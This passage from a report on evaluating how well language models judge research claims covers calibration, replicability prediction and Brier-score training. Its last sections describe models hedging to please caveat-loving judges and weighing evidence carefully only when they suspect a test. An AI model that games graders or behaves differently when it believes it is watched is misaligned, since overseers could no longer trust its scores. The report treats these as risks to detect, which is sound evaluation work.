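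Equal treatment may be wrong if earlier research supports one of the conclusions, because a model that has read this research can reasonably find that version more plausible. The test questions should therefore be about how well the report supports its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. For example, the question of whether a one-time comparison shows that diversity changed profits has the same answer in both versions. Another solution is to use invented subjects on which no research exists.

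The developer can then compare the answers pair by pair. Suppose a model warns about causation in 60 of 100 reports that favour diversity and in 45 of the 100 matching reports that don't. It warns about both reports in 40 pairs and neither in 35. The imbalance is in the other 25 pairs, where the model warns only about the report that favours diversity in 20 and only about the matching report in 5. If the model treated both sides alike, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in a thousand.

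A model would pass this test of even-handedness whether it treated both versions as proof or dismissed both. The test is therefore a useful addition to a discernment score but can't replace it.

### Can models predict which findings replicate?

The competition described by the Center for Open Science is the closest existing work, although its claims come from research papers, not white papers. The teams could use language models or any other automated method. Their scores improved greatly after the first round, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*:

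| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth by confidence | Replicated, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The third round shows why separate scores matter. The systems still distinguished strong claims from weak ones fairly well, but their calibration got worse. The teams had trained on earlier rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, and in the third round only 46% did. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. The systems' scores are based on each team's best set of predictions, so they are somewhat better than a user could expect from a system chosen in advance. The organisers want systems to score below 0.20 consistently before treating them as a practical way to assess research.

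Earlier systems did worse. SCORE, a large US-funded programme on the credibility of social science, tested people and software. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts were correct about 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. In *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that the automated systems were modestly calibrated to human judgements but could not tell replicable claims from the rest.

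Any new system should also have to beat a simple formula. If a language model reads a whole report and still can't, reading the report hasn't helped it. Vu and Faridani's formula predicted replication from little more than the original p-values. It scored 0.216 on 70 studies (lower is better), slightly ahead of the 0.220 for prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes. The formula did better in economics, the markets did better in social science, and they tied in psychology.

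Language models have done better at predicting the results of new experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4, now a very old model, was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people, even on studies that were not public when its training data ended. It ranked the effects well but consistently overestimated their size, another case of good discernment with poor calibration.

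Vivalt tested newer models on economics studies first published in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

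This is encouraging, but predicting an experiment's results from its plan is different from judging a finished white paper. Of the 39 studies Vivalt started with, 37 used random assignment, so confounders and reverse causation were rarely a problem. The plans also had no persuasive executive summaries.

### Training models to give honest confidence

Ordinary training can make calibration worse, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward:

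reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 0.9 confidence, but only −0.04 at 0.2.

They trained a small Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete:

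| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier reward improved discernment and calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration error was still seven times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on the training task, so a model trained on general questions might not be well calibrated on white papers.

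Wang and colleagues found one reason such training can fall short. Before it starts, models give confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, even when they are often wrong. Training can reward only the confidence levels a model tries, so the model learns little about low confidence. The researchers therefore first showed the model examples across the whole range. They took 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence halfway between the share that were correct and that answer's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).

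On unfamiliar questions, this first stage alone cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A developer who reported only calibration would have missed that the model had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the first stage to training with the Brier reward cut calibration error from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71.

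Both methods need many questions with known answers. Developers could use some of the labelled claims for training, but they would have to keep those claims, and any others from the same reports, out of the test.

### Answers the model already knows

A model's training data may include accounts of a claim's failure. The model would then score well by recalling the dispute, and might do much worse on a new report. Comparing its scores on claims settled before and after the date its training data ends can reveal this. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) checks whether models give more extreme probabilities, and are more often right, on questions settled before that date.

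The best protection against models already knowing the results is to use outcomes that nobody has published. The Center for Open Science kept the replication results private until the teams had submitted their predictions. Vivalt used studies released after the models' reported cut-off dates, searched for earlier disclosures in talks and abstracts, and asked the models whether they remembered a result. Developers of a white paper test could pay for new replications and keep the results private, but this would be expensive, and each result would be useful only until someone published it.

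### Too few claims and uncertain labels

Known outcomes are scarce, especially in business research. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) assembled 402 replication outcomes to train software traders. Of these, 252 came from psychology, 20 from marketing and organisational behaviour, and 5 from management. They tested the markets in which these traders operated on 30 claims.

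So small a test can't measure discernment precisely. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, and each group has n claims, the standard error of the difference in confidence is:

0.2 × √(2 ÷ n)

With 15 claims that held up and 15 that failed, the standard error is 0.07, which is too large to distinguish a real difference of 0.05 from chance. With 150 of each, it is 0.023, which is just small enough. Asking the same question several times also helps, because answers can vary between runs. In the cancer trial study, DeepSeek's forecasts from two runs correlated at only 0.60 to 0.67, and an apparent finding from the earlier run disappeared in the later one.

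Expert panels can supply more labels, but experts disagree even when they have the same data. In SCORE, at least five independent analysts examined each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite.

Wrong labels make a good model look worse. If a panel is right three times out of four, a quarter of the claims in each group belong in the other, which halves the measured difference in confidence, from 0.45 to about 0.23 for the discerning model. Developers should score panel-labelled claims separately from those with replications, and leave out claims on which the panel is evenly split.

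### Judges that like caveats

Tests like this often use language models to grade the wording of answers, and some of these judges prefer unnecessary caveats, as Liao and colleagues found with AI reviewers. The model being tested could then improve its score by hedging everything. Developers can check for this by adding a redundant caveat to some of the answers and seeing whether the judge's scores rise.

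The judge also needs a narrow task. Asking it "Does the answer mention that McKinsey measured profits before diversity?" is much safer than asking "Is the answer suitably cautious?" People should grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer should report how often their grades match the judge's.

### Models that notice the test

A prompt such as "Assess how reliable this claim is" makes it obvious what the developer wants to see. A model that does well on such a prompt might still repeat the claim without checking it when a user asks for a slide. The test should therefore present each claim twice, once with a direct request to assess it and once within an ordinary task, such as summarising five documents or drafting a press release. The scores from ordinary tasks deserve more emphasis because they are closer to what users will get.

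Developers should include some tasks that contain no weak claims. These make the test less obvious and show how often the model warns about evidence that is sound. If the model's reasoning is available, developers can check whether it mentions being tested, and compare its scores on tasks where it does and doesn't. Users would place too much trust in a model that weighs evidence carefully only when it suspects a test.
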